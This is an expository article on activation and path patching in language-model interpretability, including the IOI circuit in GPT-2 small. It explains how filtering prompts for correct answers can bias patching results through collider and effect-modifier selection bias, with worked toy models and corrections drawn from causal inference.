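# Selection effects in activation patching and claims that a circuit is general

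## What activation patching and path patching measure

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in a chosen respect, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained models into algorithms a person can follow. The result is usually a circuit, a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour.

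A patching result depends on which prompts researchers choose, what they change in them, and how they score and average the results. These choices can make a component look important or unimportant. How much a circuit found on one set of prompts reveals about the model in general is therefore partly a statistical question. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has relevant results on selection. Where selection enters depends on what a patching experiment measures.

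### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and updates that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of the initial vector and the layers' outputs, and later layers can use the outputs of earlier ones.

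A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much to weight, or "attend to", that position and each earlier one, and copies over a transformed version of what the stream holds at those positions. The head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. The MLP is a small neural network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

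GPT-2 small, the model in most of the examples below, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. An activation is the value that any part of the model produces on a particular prompt.

### Three runs of the model

The stock illustration uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The first is the clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, here answering "Paris". The second is the corrupted prompt, changed so that the right answer differs, here "Rome". Together they form a contrastive pair. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the experiment as three runs:

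1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its stored clean value. Everything after that point computes as usual.

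If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component carried some of the information that separates the two prompts. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PatchLens*, from a tool they built to teach the method to non-experts. When they copied the state of the residual stream at the word "Tower", at layer 20, into a run on the Colosseum prompt, the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Researchers repeat the patched run for every component of interest to map the effect at each place in the model.

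Many studies measure the movement with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer (here, "Paris" minus "Rome"). Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and patching one head in the corrupted run raises it to −1. The patching effect of that head is then 2, the increase from −3 to −1.

Both prompts are English sentences that name a landmark and ask for a location. A component that processes only this shared content will have nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect, even if the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces the difference between the two prompts. If the English sentence about the Colosseum is paired with an Italian one, the same experiment finds where the model represents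 language. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. They call this noising and the version above denoising. The two methods can give different results about which components matter.

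### Patching as causal mediation analysis

The theory behind the method, causal mediation analysis, predates transformers. It measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin that has its own effect on the disease. For a single patient, the natural indirect effect of the drug is how the outcome would change if the doctor withheld the drug but gave the patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken under treatment. This is written Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*), where Y is the outcome, x* is no treatment, x is treatment, and Z(x) is the aspirin intake under treatment.

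Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with the prompt as the treatment and a neuron or attention head as the mediator. They studied gender bias by comparing the probabilities a model gave to "he" and "she". After "The nurse said that", these were about 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

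This experiment is hardly ever possible with patients. A doctor can learn how much aspirin someone would take under treatment only by treating them, and then they are no longer an untreated patient. Nobody can observe the same unit under two different treatments, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't arise with a language model, since a researcher can run the same prompt again under any intervention. The researcher can therefore compute the indirect effect for a single pair, whereas an epidemiologist has to estimate indirect effects from groups of people, using assumptions.

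That number still depends on context, because the residual stream carries information around every component. Patching one head leaves the rest of the model working from the other prompt, and the output depends on the combination. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a noising effect contains an interaction term, which measures how far the component's influence depends on what the rest of the model is carrying. The experiment therefore gives an exact but narrow measurement of what changing one activation does while everything that bypasses it stays the same. It does not assign each component a fixed share of the credit for a behaviour.

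Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) complains that some researchers also use "activation patching" for quite different operations, such as setting activations to zero.

### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely wrong answer is "John", the subject. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

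Wang and colleagues made their prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots that a program fills with names, places and objects. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the other words from short handmade lists, using only single-token words. Each template came in two versions, with the subject named first or second in the opening clause. For the contrasting prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats and no single answer stands out.

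Over 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference between the indirect object and the subject averaged 3.56, and the model gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which also uses IOI as its test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The gap probably comes from different definitions of a correct answer, since the model can give "Mary" a higher logit than "John" and still rank a third word, such as "the", above both.

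### Path patching

Patching a whole component changes everything that reads from it, but researchers often want to know whether one head influences another directly. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test this.

A toy network shows the difference. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, consider one with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream, so that the output is

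f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The output of f₀ reaches the end by two routes, once through f₁ and once directly. Let x be the clean input and x′ the corrupted one. Patching the whole of f₀ with its corrupted value changes it in both places:

f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x′) + x.

Patching only the path through f₁ changes it in one:

f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalize this to any set of paths in any network. In effect, they give each path its own copy of the input and replace the copies they choose with the corrupted input. The result is what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

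In a real transformer the procedure of Wang and colleagues starts from a sender head and one or more receivers. A receiver may be the queries, keys or values of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. The steps are these:

1. Run the model on the clean and on the corrupted prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Let the MLP layers recompute, and record the value that the receiver would now have.
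3. Run the clean prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary clean run.

Freezing the other heads blocks indirect paths through them. The MLP layers are not frozen, so a path that this procedure treats as "direct" may still pass through several of them. This use of "direct" is a convention. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the way researchers draw the network as a graph determines which influences count as direct.

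Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of attention heads that path patching can tell apart but patching whole components cannot. In the first, head A affects the output only through head B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Path patching can distinguish them because only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

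### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. They then used the queries of the first three heads as receivers, found four more heads, and continued this way towards the input. The table lists the main classes of heads in the order information passes through them.

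| Class | Main heads | Role on the prompt about Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, pick up this signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
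| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The table omits two classes: the previous-token heads, whose output the induction heads use, and the backup name movers. The backup name movers do little until the regular name movers are disabled, and then they take over. Knocking out all three regular name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. When Wang and colleagues instead replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

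Patching whole heads would not have found all this. Zhang and Nanda tried it on the same task, using logit difference as the metric, and detected only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit requires path patching and a good deal of manual inspection.

### From one pair to a population of pairs

The patching effect S(c, x, x′) of component c on clean prompt x and corrupted prompt x′ is the output measure in the patched run minus the output measure in the same run without the patch. For denoising, the unpatched run is the corrupted run, as in Zhang and Nanda. For noising, it is the clean run, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026).

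Hardly anyone cares about a single pair. A study of IOI means to say something about how the model handles sentences of that kind, and so its real target is an average,

μ(c) = E[S(c, x, x′)],

where the expectation runs over the target population, the set of pairs about which the study means to make its claim. What the study reports is the mean of S over the pairs it has. Wang and colleagues, for instance, averaged their path patching results over more than 200.

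For a single pair, S has no sampling error or confounding, because the researcher intervened on the activation and computed the outcome. The average over pairs can have both, because it depends on which pairs are in the set. For example, patching a head might lower the logit difference by 1.0 on prompts that name the subject first and by 0.2 on prompts that name it second. The average drop is then 0.6 in a set with equal numbers of both, and 0.92 in a set where nine out of ten prompts name the subject first. Every measurement in both sets is correct, and adding more pairs in the same nine-to-one mix would only bring the average closer to 0.92. If the study's claim concerns an even mix, 0.92 is the wrong number, and checking the individual runs would not reveal the error.

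Méloux and colleagues found that patching effects vary between IOI prompts from the same generator, though this does not settle how much the variation undermines a finished circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of the behaviour, so evidence for a narrow explanation does not count as evidence for a broad one. They add that the average effect can be small while the effect on some inputs is very large, and that those inputs may use a different mechanism. This strict reading is safe, but most readers of a circuit paper want to know about more than the sentences it tested. To judge a broader claim, they need to know how the prompt pairs were selected.

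A patching study involves a series of choices. Researchers pick a behaviour and write or collect prompts that show it, and they may drop prompts on which the model fails or is uncertain. They decide what to change in the corrupted prompt. They choose the size of the components to patch, the direction of patching and the activation to insert. They also choose an output measure, decide whether to divide each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and average over prompt pairs. Then they set a threshold for including components in the circuit and test the circuit on the same prompts or on new ones.

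## Two kinds of selection bias and the patching results each one affects

Choosing which prompts to keep in a patching study raises a problem that epidemiologists have studied since the 1940s. Epidemiologists can seldom examine everyone they want to make claims about, so they study the patients who came to a hospital or the volunteers who answered an advertisement. This selection can distort correlations between the things that influence it, and it can shift an average effect away from its value in the population. Dropping prompts can cause either bias, depending on what researchers calculate from the prompts that remain.

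### Selecting on a common effect

Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, pointed out that two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be correlated among hospital patients if both make admission more likely. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 10% have disease D and, independently, 10% have disease E. Then 10 people have both, 90 have only D and 90 have only E. If the hospital admits everyone with either disease and nobody else, it has 190 patients. Of the 100 patients with E, 10 have D, the same rate as in the population, but all 90 patients without E have D. Someone who saw only the hospital's records might conclude that E protects against D.

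Admission is a collider here, meaning a variable that two others influence. Elwert and Winship (2014) give a more familiar case, which the online textbook section *Covariates* retells. Suppose talent and beauty are unrelated in general, and either can bring success in Hollywood. A successful actor who lacks one must then have the other, so the two are negatively correlated among successful actors.

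Two variables can be associated because one causes the other, because they have a common cause, or because the researcher restricted the data to one value of a common effect, called a collider. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, argued that many biases with separate names share this last structure, including nonresponse bias and the bias from patients dropping out of a study. Chance also produces associations, but those shrink as the sample grows, whereas an association due to a collider does not.

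Selecting on an effect of a collider can also make the collider's causes correlate. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and people diagnosed with it take a diuretic. The gene variant and smoking then correlate among people who take the diuretic. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argued in *Collider scope* that selection can substantially bias associations. They observed that researchers readily accept that selection distorts estimates of how common something is, but often assume that it leaves associations more or less intact.

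### Selecting on an effect modifier

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in people under 50 and by 2 points in older people, and a trial recruits only people under 50. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, so 10 points is the correct estimate for the people in the trial. But if half of all adults are under 50, the average effect across all adults is 6 points. Age is an effect modifier, meaning that the size of the effect varies with it, and the trial selected participants by age.

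Whether this counts as selection bias depends on the definition. Hernán and colleagues reserved the term for bias from restricting on a common effect, or collider. They noted that volunteer bias cannot occur in a trial that randomizes people only after they agree to take part, because random assignment cannot influence who already agreed. In *Invited Commentary* (2017), Hernán added that selecting on a factor that is not a collider can also cause selection bias if, among other conditions, the exposure affects the outcome.

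Lu, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Clearer Definition of Selection Bias When Estimating Causal Effects*, proposed to use the term for any departure from the true effect in the population before selection, if selecting the sample caused it. They call it type 1 when it comes from restricting the data to some values of a collider (or of something the collider influences), and type 2 when it comes from restricting the data to some values of an effect modifier. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, set out the arithmetic behind this division:

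estimate − population effect = (estimate − true effect in the sample) + (true effect in the sample − population effect).

The first bracket is type 1 bias and the second is type 2. In the blood-pressure trial, type 1 bias is zero and type 2 bias is 10 − 6 = 4.

Some epidemiologists would object to treating every unrepresentative sample as biased. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) warns against confusing selection bias with a lack of representativeness, citing a classic study of smoking and lung cancer among British doctors. The doctors were not a random sample of any wider population, but the finding was still important and correct. The same defence applies to some claims in patching studies. To show that GPT-2 small contains a head that copies names, a study only needs to find the head doing so in a few templates. A claim about how much the head contributes on average,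 or that it is the main route to the answer, depends much more on the mix of prompts.

### Patching a filtered set of prompts

Researchers who filter their prompts usually use unpatched runs to do it, so the patch cannot influence which pairs enter the study. In this respect patching resembles a trial that randomizes people after they have agreed to take part. Each pair also serves as its own control, so the measured mean over the kept pairs is exactly the mean effect in those pairs, with zero type 1 bias.

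A study can lose this protection if it filters again after patching. Suppose a researcher discards runs with garbled output separately for the patched and unpatched runs. The two averages then cover different pairs, so their difference combines the effect of the patch with the effect of changing which pairs are included. Mathur and Shpitser call such a quantity the net treatment difference. Their example is a company that gives its staff more control over their work to reduce sick days. The programme might also persuade people with chronic health conditions to stay, which changes the makeup of the workforce. In a patching study, discarding the whole pair whenever either run is garbled ensures that both averages cover the same pairs. But the surviving pairs will then differ between components, which makes the components harder to rank.

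Even when the researcher filters only once, before patching, the average over the kept pairs can differ from the average over the target population. A filter for correct answers selects on the logit difference, which includes a head's own contribution, so the prompts that pass tend to be ones on which that head contributed more. This makes the logit difference an effect modifier almost by construction. It is also a collider, because several heads influence it.

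One filter can therefore cause both problems. Selection on an effect modifier affects the average of patching effects over the kept prompts, while collider bias affects correlations between effects or contributions across those prompts.

### A model with two heads

A simple model lets us calculate both. Let the logit difference on a clean prompt be A + B, where A and B are the contributions of two heads. Across all prompts, A and B are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network answers correctly when A + B is above zero, and the researcher keeps only those prompts. Since neither head favours the right answer on average, the network is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

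The calculation is easiest with the sum T = A + B and the difference D = A − B. Both are normal with variance 2, and they are independent of each other. Keeping only prompts with T > 0 therefore changes the distribution of T and leaves D alone. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ², restricted to positive values, has mean σ√(2/π) and variance σ²(1 − 2/π). With σ² = 2 this gives

E[T | T > 0] = 2/√π ≈ 1.13

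Var(T | T > 0) = 2 − 4/π ≈ 0.73.

By symmetry each head supplies half of the mean, so the average contribution of A rises from 0 to 1/√π, or about 0.56, and that of B does the same. For the correlation, write A = (T + D)/2 and B = (T − D)/2. Among the kept prompts,

Cov(A, B) = (Var T − Var D)/4 = (2 − 4/π − 2)/4 = −1/π

Var(A) = Var(B) = (Var T + Var D)/4 = 1 − 1/π.

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −1/(π − 1), or about −0.47. Over all prompts it is zero.

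Deriving patching effects from contributions requires assuming additivity, meaning that the logit difference is the sum of the heads' contributions and that replacing one contribution leaves the other unchanged. Let A′ be the first head's contribution on the corrupted prompt, measured with the same two answer words as on the clean prompt. Copying the head's clean activation into the corrupted run changes the logit difference by A − A′. If the researcher has not filtered the corrupted prompts, and A′ is independent of the clean prompt with mean 0, the mean patching effect is about 0.56.

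Many researchers would also want the network to answer the corrupted prompt correctly. If the corrupted prompt's right answer is the clean prompt's wrong answer, this means keeping only pairs in which A′ + B′ is below zero. The mean of A′ is then −0.56, and the mean patching effect becomes 0.56 − (−0.56), or about 1.13, whereas over all pairs it would be zero.

Filtering therefore makes two heads that push the network towards random answers look like a mechanism. Each measurement is correct, because the heads did push the network towards the right answer on the kept prompts. But they pushed it away from the right answer on just as many other prompts, which the filter removed.

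Researchers rarely look for circuits behind behaviours that a model shows only half the time, and the bias is smaller when the model is usually right. The table shows the result when both heads have the same nonzero mean, chosen to produce the accuracy in the first column.

| Share of prompts the network answers correctly | Rise in each head's mean contribution after filtering | Correlation between the heads after filtering |
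|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.99 | −0.64 |
| 50% | 0.56 | −0.47 |
| 80% | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −0.03 |

GPT-2 small has 99.3% accuracy on IOI, so by this reasoning dropping the failures would hardly matter there, though it could matter a lot on a task with 80% accuracy.

Both distortions also shrink as more heads contribute to the behaviour. With n independent heads of this kind and an accuracy of 50%, the mean of each rises by √(2/(πn)), and the correlation between any two is −2/(πn − 2). For ten heads, these are 0.25 and −0.07. The correlation shrinks faster than the shift in the mean, so collider bias mainly matters for behaviours that depend on a few components.

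Additivity is only an approximation for a real transformer, because heads interact, as the backup name movers do, and most models rescale the final vector before computing the logits. The figures show how large the distortions can be in a simple case, but they are not suitable for correcting the results of a real study.

### Correlations across the kept prompts

In the toy model, heads A and B do not compensate for each other, but their contributions have a correlation of −0.47 over the kept prompts. A researcher who plots only those prompts could easily conclude that one head does more when the other does less. The correlation arises because if A is weak on a kept prompt, B must be strong; otherwise the network would have answered wrongly and the researcher would have dropped the prompt. The discarded prompts show the same correlation. It disappears only when the researcher pools the kept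 and discarded prompts, since both heads tend to be high in the kept half and low in the discarded half.

Correlating patching effects instead of contributions doesn't avoid this selection bias, because comparing effects between prompts is observational even though each effect comes from an intervention. If the corrupted prompts are neutral, so that A′ and B′ are both zero, the effects are A and B, and the correlation is again −0.47. If A′ and B′ vary independently across unfiltered corrupted prompts, the correlation weakens to −1/(2π − 1), or about −0.19. Filtering the corrupted prompts as well brings it back to −0.47.

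The spurious correlation can also be positive. Hernán and colleagues explain that its sign depends on how the two causes combine. When either cause is enough to produce the outcome, selecting on the outcome makes the causes negatively correlated, as in the hospital. When the outcome needs both, they can become positively correlated. Suppose two heads are each independently active on a random half of the prompts, and the network is right 90% of the time when both are active and 30% otherwise. Among the correct answers, the second head is active on 75% of the prompts where the first is active and on 50% of the others. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that one head triggers the other.

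In a special case, the correlation appears on only one side of the filter. If the probability of a correct answer is the product of one factor for each head, the heads remain independent among the correct answers but become dependent among the errors. A study of the errors would then find a relation between the heads that a study of the correct answers would not.

The same bias can arise between a head and a property of the prompts, instead of between two heads. If we add a difficulty d to the toy model, so that the network is right when A + B > d, the mean contribution of A after filtering is 0.56 on easy prompts (d = 0) and 0.92 on harder ones (d = 1). The mean is higher on harder prompts because they pass the filter only when the contributions are unusually large. The head behaves identically on both kinds of prompt, but the results would seem to show that the network relies on it more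 when the task is hard.

These cases are arguments from simple models. The patching literature doesn't seem to contain a documented circuit claim that rests on such a correlation, though it is easy to go from "these heads are anticorrelated" to "these heads compensate." Testing for compensation requires intervening on one head and checking whether the other changes, as Wang and colleagues did when they disabled the name movers and saw other heads take over. In the toy model, the same test would correctly find no compensation, because patching A doesn't change B.

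Researchers have described the same error in feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each input feature matters to a prediction. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, examine Shapley values, which average how much a prediction changes on learning one feature, over the different sets of other features one might already know. Their example is a patient who ate breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0):

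G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + U,

where U is random noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But glucose is a collider, and among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to be diabetic. With a reading of 125, a patient who ate nothing almost certainly has diabetes, and one with C = 100 almost certainly does not. The Shapley value of C is accordingly negative at high intakes, as if one big breakfast protected against diabetes.

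Martin and Haufe keep the Shapley formula but treat the other features as set by intervention instead of observed. If someone fixes the glucose value from outside, it no longer carries information about its causes, and the importance of C drops to zero. They reject the simpler fix of scoring each feature alone because some features matter only in combination. Their method requires the user to know the causal structure of the data. A researcher who patches a network can meet this requirement more easily, because they know the network's wiring and can intervene on any component.

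### Recovering the average for the target population

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) shows that, with no other information, one can recover the distribution of an outcome Y given X from selected data if and only if selection is independent of Y once X is known. The proof uses two worlds that produce identical selected data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. In the first, Y is 1 for half of the units whatever X is, and units enter the sample with probability α if Y = 1 and β if Y = 0. The share with Y = 1 in the sample is then α/(α + β), which is 75% for α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. In the second world, selection is unrelated to Y and the true share is 75%.

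Outside information can help. Suppose the researcher knows how some property Z is distributed in the whole population, and selection is independent of the outcome once X and Z are known. Provided that Z also deals with any confounding, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, selected) P(z),

where do(x) means setting X to x by intervention. In words, one takes the result within each value of Z from the selected data and averages these results using the population's mix.

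For patching, Z could be the template or the order of the names. In the earlier example, nine out of ten prompts named the subject first, and the average drop was 0.92. The formula weights the drops for the two orders equally, which gives 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the correct value for an even mix.

Reweighting the templates works only if the researcher chose the prompts within each template without regard to the size of the effect. A filter for correct answers violates this condition because, within any one template, the prompts that pass are those on which the heads happened to contribute more. Reweighting the templates does not correct this.

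Inverse probability weighting, the other standard correction, has the same problem. Hernán and colleagues give the example of four similar women in a study, three of whom drop out. The fourth had a 1 in 4 chance of staying, so she receives a weight of 4 to represent the three who left as well as herself. The method assumes that she resembles them in whatever affects the outcome, and that everyone had some chance of staying. Filtering prompts for correct answers violates both assumptions, because a prompt that the model answers wrongly has no chance of passing, and the prompts that pass differ from it in ways that affect the outcome.

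An epidemiologist would be stuck at this point, because the patients who left are gone. Bareinboim and colleagues write that selection bias can rarely be detected at all, in experiments or in observational data. In a patching study, the dropped prompts are usually still in a file, and the researcher can run the same patches on them. If a share p of the pairs passed the filter, the bias in the mean is

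mean of kept − mean of all = (1 − p) × (mean of kept − mean of dropped).

In the toy model with unfiltered corrupted prompts, this is 0.5 × (0.56 + 0.56) = 0.56, the full distortion. A random sample of the dropped pairs is enough for an estimate. In the toy model, the mean of 200 such pairs would have a standard error below 0.1.

Running the dropped prompts measures the bias only relative to the prompts the researcher started with. To study sentences that no template could produce, someone would have to write or collect new prompts.

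A study may also be intended to explain only the model's correct answers. The target population is then the prompts the model answers correctly, and 0.56 is the right average for it. That average does not predict the effect of patching the head on a new prompt if the model's answer has not yet been checked. The correlation of −0.47 also accurately describes the correctly answered prompts, but that does not make it better evidence of compensation.

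## Choosing prompts: filtering by correct answers and by confidence

Many researchers drop the prompts that a model gets wrong before they patch anything, mainly because there must be a behaviour to explain. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-2 small correctly answers only 6% of simple four-option questions about the colour of an object. Random guessing would do better, so a circuit for multiple-choice questions in GPT-2 small would explain an ability the model doesn't have. Mueller and colleagues say that for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful, the model should generally perform the task well on both clean and corrupted prompts.

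Filtering for correct answers is also practical, because denoising is used to find which clean activations restore the right answer. If the clean run gave a wrong answer, there is little to restore.

Both reasons are good. The problem arises when researchers use results from only the prompts a model gets right to make claims about how the model does arithmetic or recalls facts in general.

### Filters in published studies

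Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They had the model continue the beginnings of factual sentences and kept the cases in which it produced the right answer before any other capitalized word. The text up to that answer became the prompt, and they sampled 1,000 of these prompts. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so there was no second prompt to filter. On these "known" facts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of only 27.0%, which fell to 8.47% with the noise.

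Meng and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They reused the same prompts but dropped those where the larger model predicted a different word. The results looked similar across models, but each comparison covers only facts that both GPT-2 XL and the larger model get right. The larger model might handle facts differently when only it knows them, which this comparison would miss.

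*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used arithmetic prompts such as "226 – 68 =". It kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, to reduce noise and leave out components that do not contribute to correct answers. For each operation, it used 100 of these prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it. The corrupted prompt was a random one with a different result, such as "21 + 17 =".

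Filtering by correct answers can remove many prompts. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on prompts of the same form with numbers up to 500. Llama3-8B, the main model Nikankin and colleagues studied, got between 74% (multiplication) and 88% (subtraction) right, so the filter would drop 12% to 26% of such prompts. Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues also studied, got only 25% of the additions right, so the filter would drop 75% of them.

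Some researchers filter the corrupted prompts too. One part of MIB tests whether a chosen piece of an activation stands for a concept, such as the carried digit in an addition. There, Mueller and colleagues drop an example if the model is wrong on the clean prompt or on any corrupted prompt used with it. Gemma-2 2B answers 65% of the additions correctly. If it were equally accurate on the corrupted prompts and its errors were independent, 0.65², or 42%, of the pairs would remain. Rai and colleagues used a weaker rule in their patching experiments. On the corrupted prompt, the model had to score that prompt's answer above the clean prompt's answer, and they relaxed the rule where no prompt met it. Filtering both prompts can increase the bias as well as discard more examples. In the model with two heads, it doubled the mean patching effect.

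### How far a filter can move an average

As the previous section showed, the bias in the mean is the share of prompts excluded times the difference between the mean effects on the kept and excluded prompts. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly, and patching a certain head raises the logit difference by 1 on each of those 80 and lowers it by 2 on each of the other 20. Researchers who drop the prompts the model answered incorrectly will report a mean effect of 1.0, but the mean over all 100 prompts is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. The bias is 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6, which is larger than the unfiltered mean.

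We can also use the formula to check when excluding prompts is unlikely to distort the average much. If the average effect on the kept prompts is 1 and 20% of prompts are excluded, an average effect of −4 on the excluded prompts would bring the overall average to zero. With 35% excluded, −1.9 would be enough. With 1% excluded, it would take −99, which is hardly plausible for a logit difference. When the error rate is low, we can therefore trust the average, but we still don't know how the errors come about.

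*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives the same bias in another form for tests of whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer. In these tests, researchers alter the reasoning and check whether the answer responds. If they use only questions the model answered correctly, the bias is the covariance between the tendency to respond and the tendency to be correct, divided by the probability of being correct. In the example above, the covariance between the effect and passing the filter is 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.48, and 0.48/0.8 is again 0.6. This form is more convenient when the model samples its answers at random, because each prompt then has some probability of passing instead of always passing or always failing.

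Few studies have measured the difference between kept and excluded prompts, but Nikankin and colleagues come close. They found that Llama3-8B does arithmetic with many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron, for instance, raises the logits of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. They compared 50 prompts the model got right with 50 it got wrong. More of these neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, but their total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower. Filtering by correct answers therefore probably raises these neurons' average contribution to that logit slightly. But they had chosen the neurons by patching correctly answered prompts, so a neuron that matters only when the model fails could easily be missing from the comparison.

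*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) directly tests a filter for correct answers, though for a different method. The method trains a small component to find the part of an activation that holds the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The filter kept 383 of 440 training prompts for Gemma-2 2B and 360 of 440 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Training on all 440 lowered the score by 0.9 and 1.8 points, respectively. Both versions were evaluated on the same test pairs, so the experiment measures how the filter affects training. The result is mildly reassuring about that effect, but it doesn't show how the component would do on the excluded prompts.

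### Correct answers that are guesses

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorized the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,209 facts from the dataset of Meng and colleagues that GPT-2 XL gets right. In 510 cases, the model had probably used a shortcut of this kind. In 365, the subject's Wikipedia page had so few visits that the model was unlikely to have memorized the fact.

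Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for different ways of arriving at an answer. They called a prediction confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and they classed plausible answers that failed this test as guesswork. Exact recall required a confident and correct answer, a well-known subject and no sign of a shortcut. For the heuristics set, they used invented people because the model could not have memorized anything about them.

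Saynova and colleagues then repeated the experiment of Meng and colleagues on 1,000 prompts of each kind. For exact recall, the MLPs in the middle layers stood out at the last token of the subject's name, as Meng and colleagues had found. For guesswork, the late layers mattered most, at the last token of the prompt. For heuristics, no position stood out. A mix of the three kinds in roughly equal parts showed the same pattern as exact recall, although the other two kinds, about two thirds of the prompts, did not show it when tested separately.

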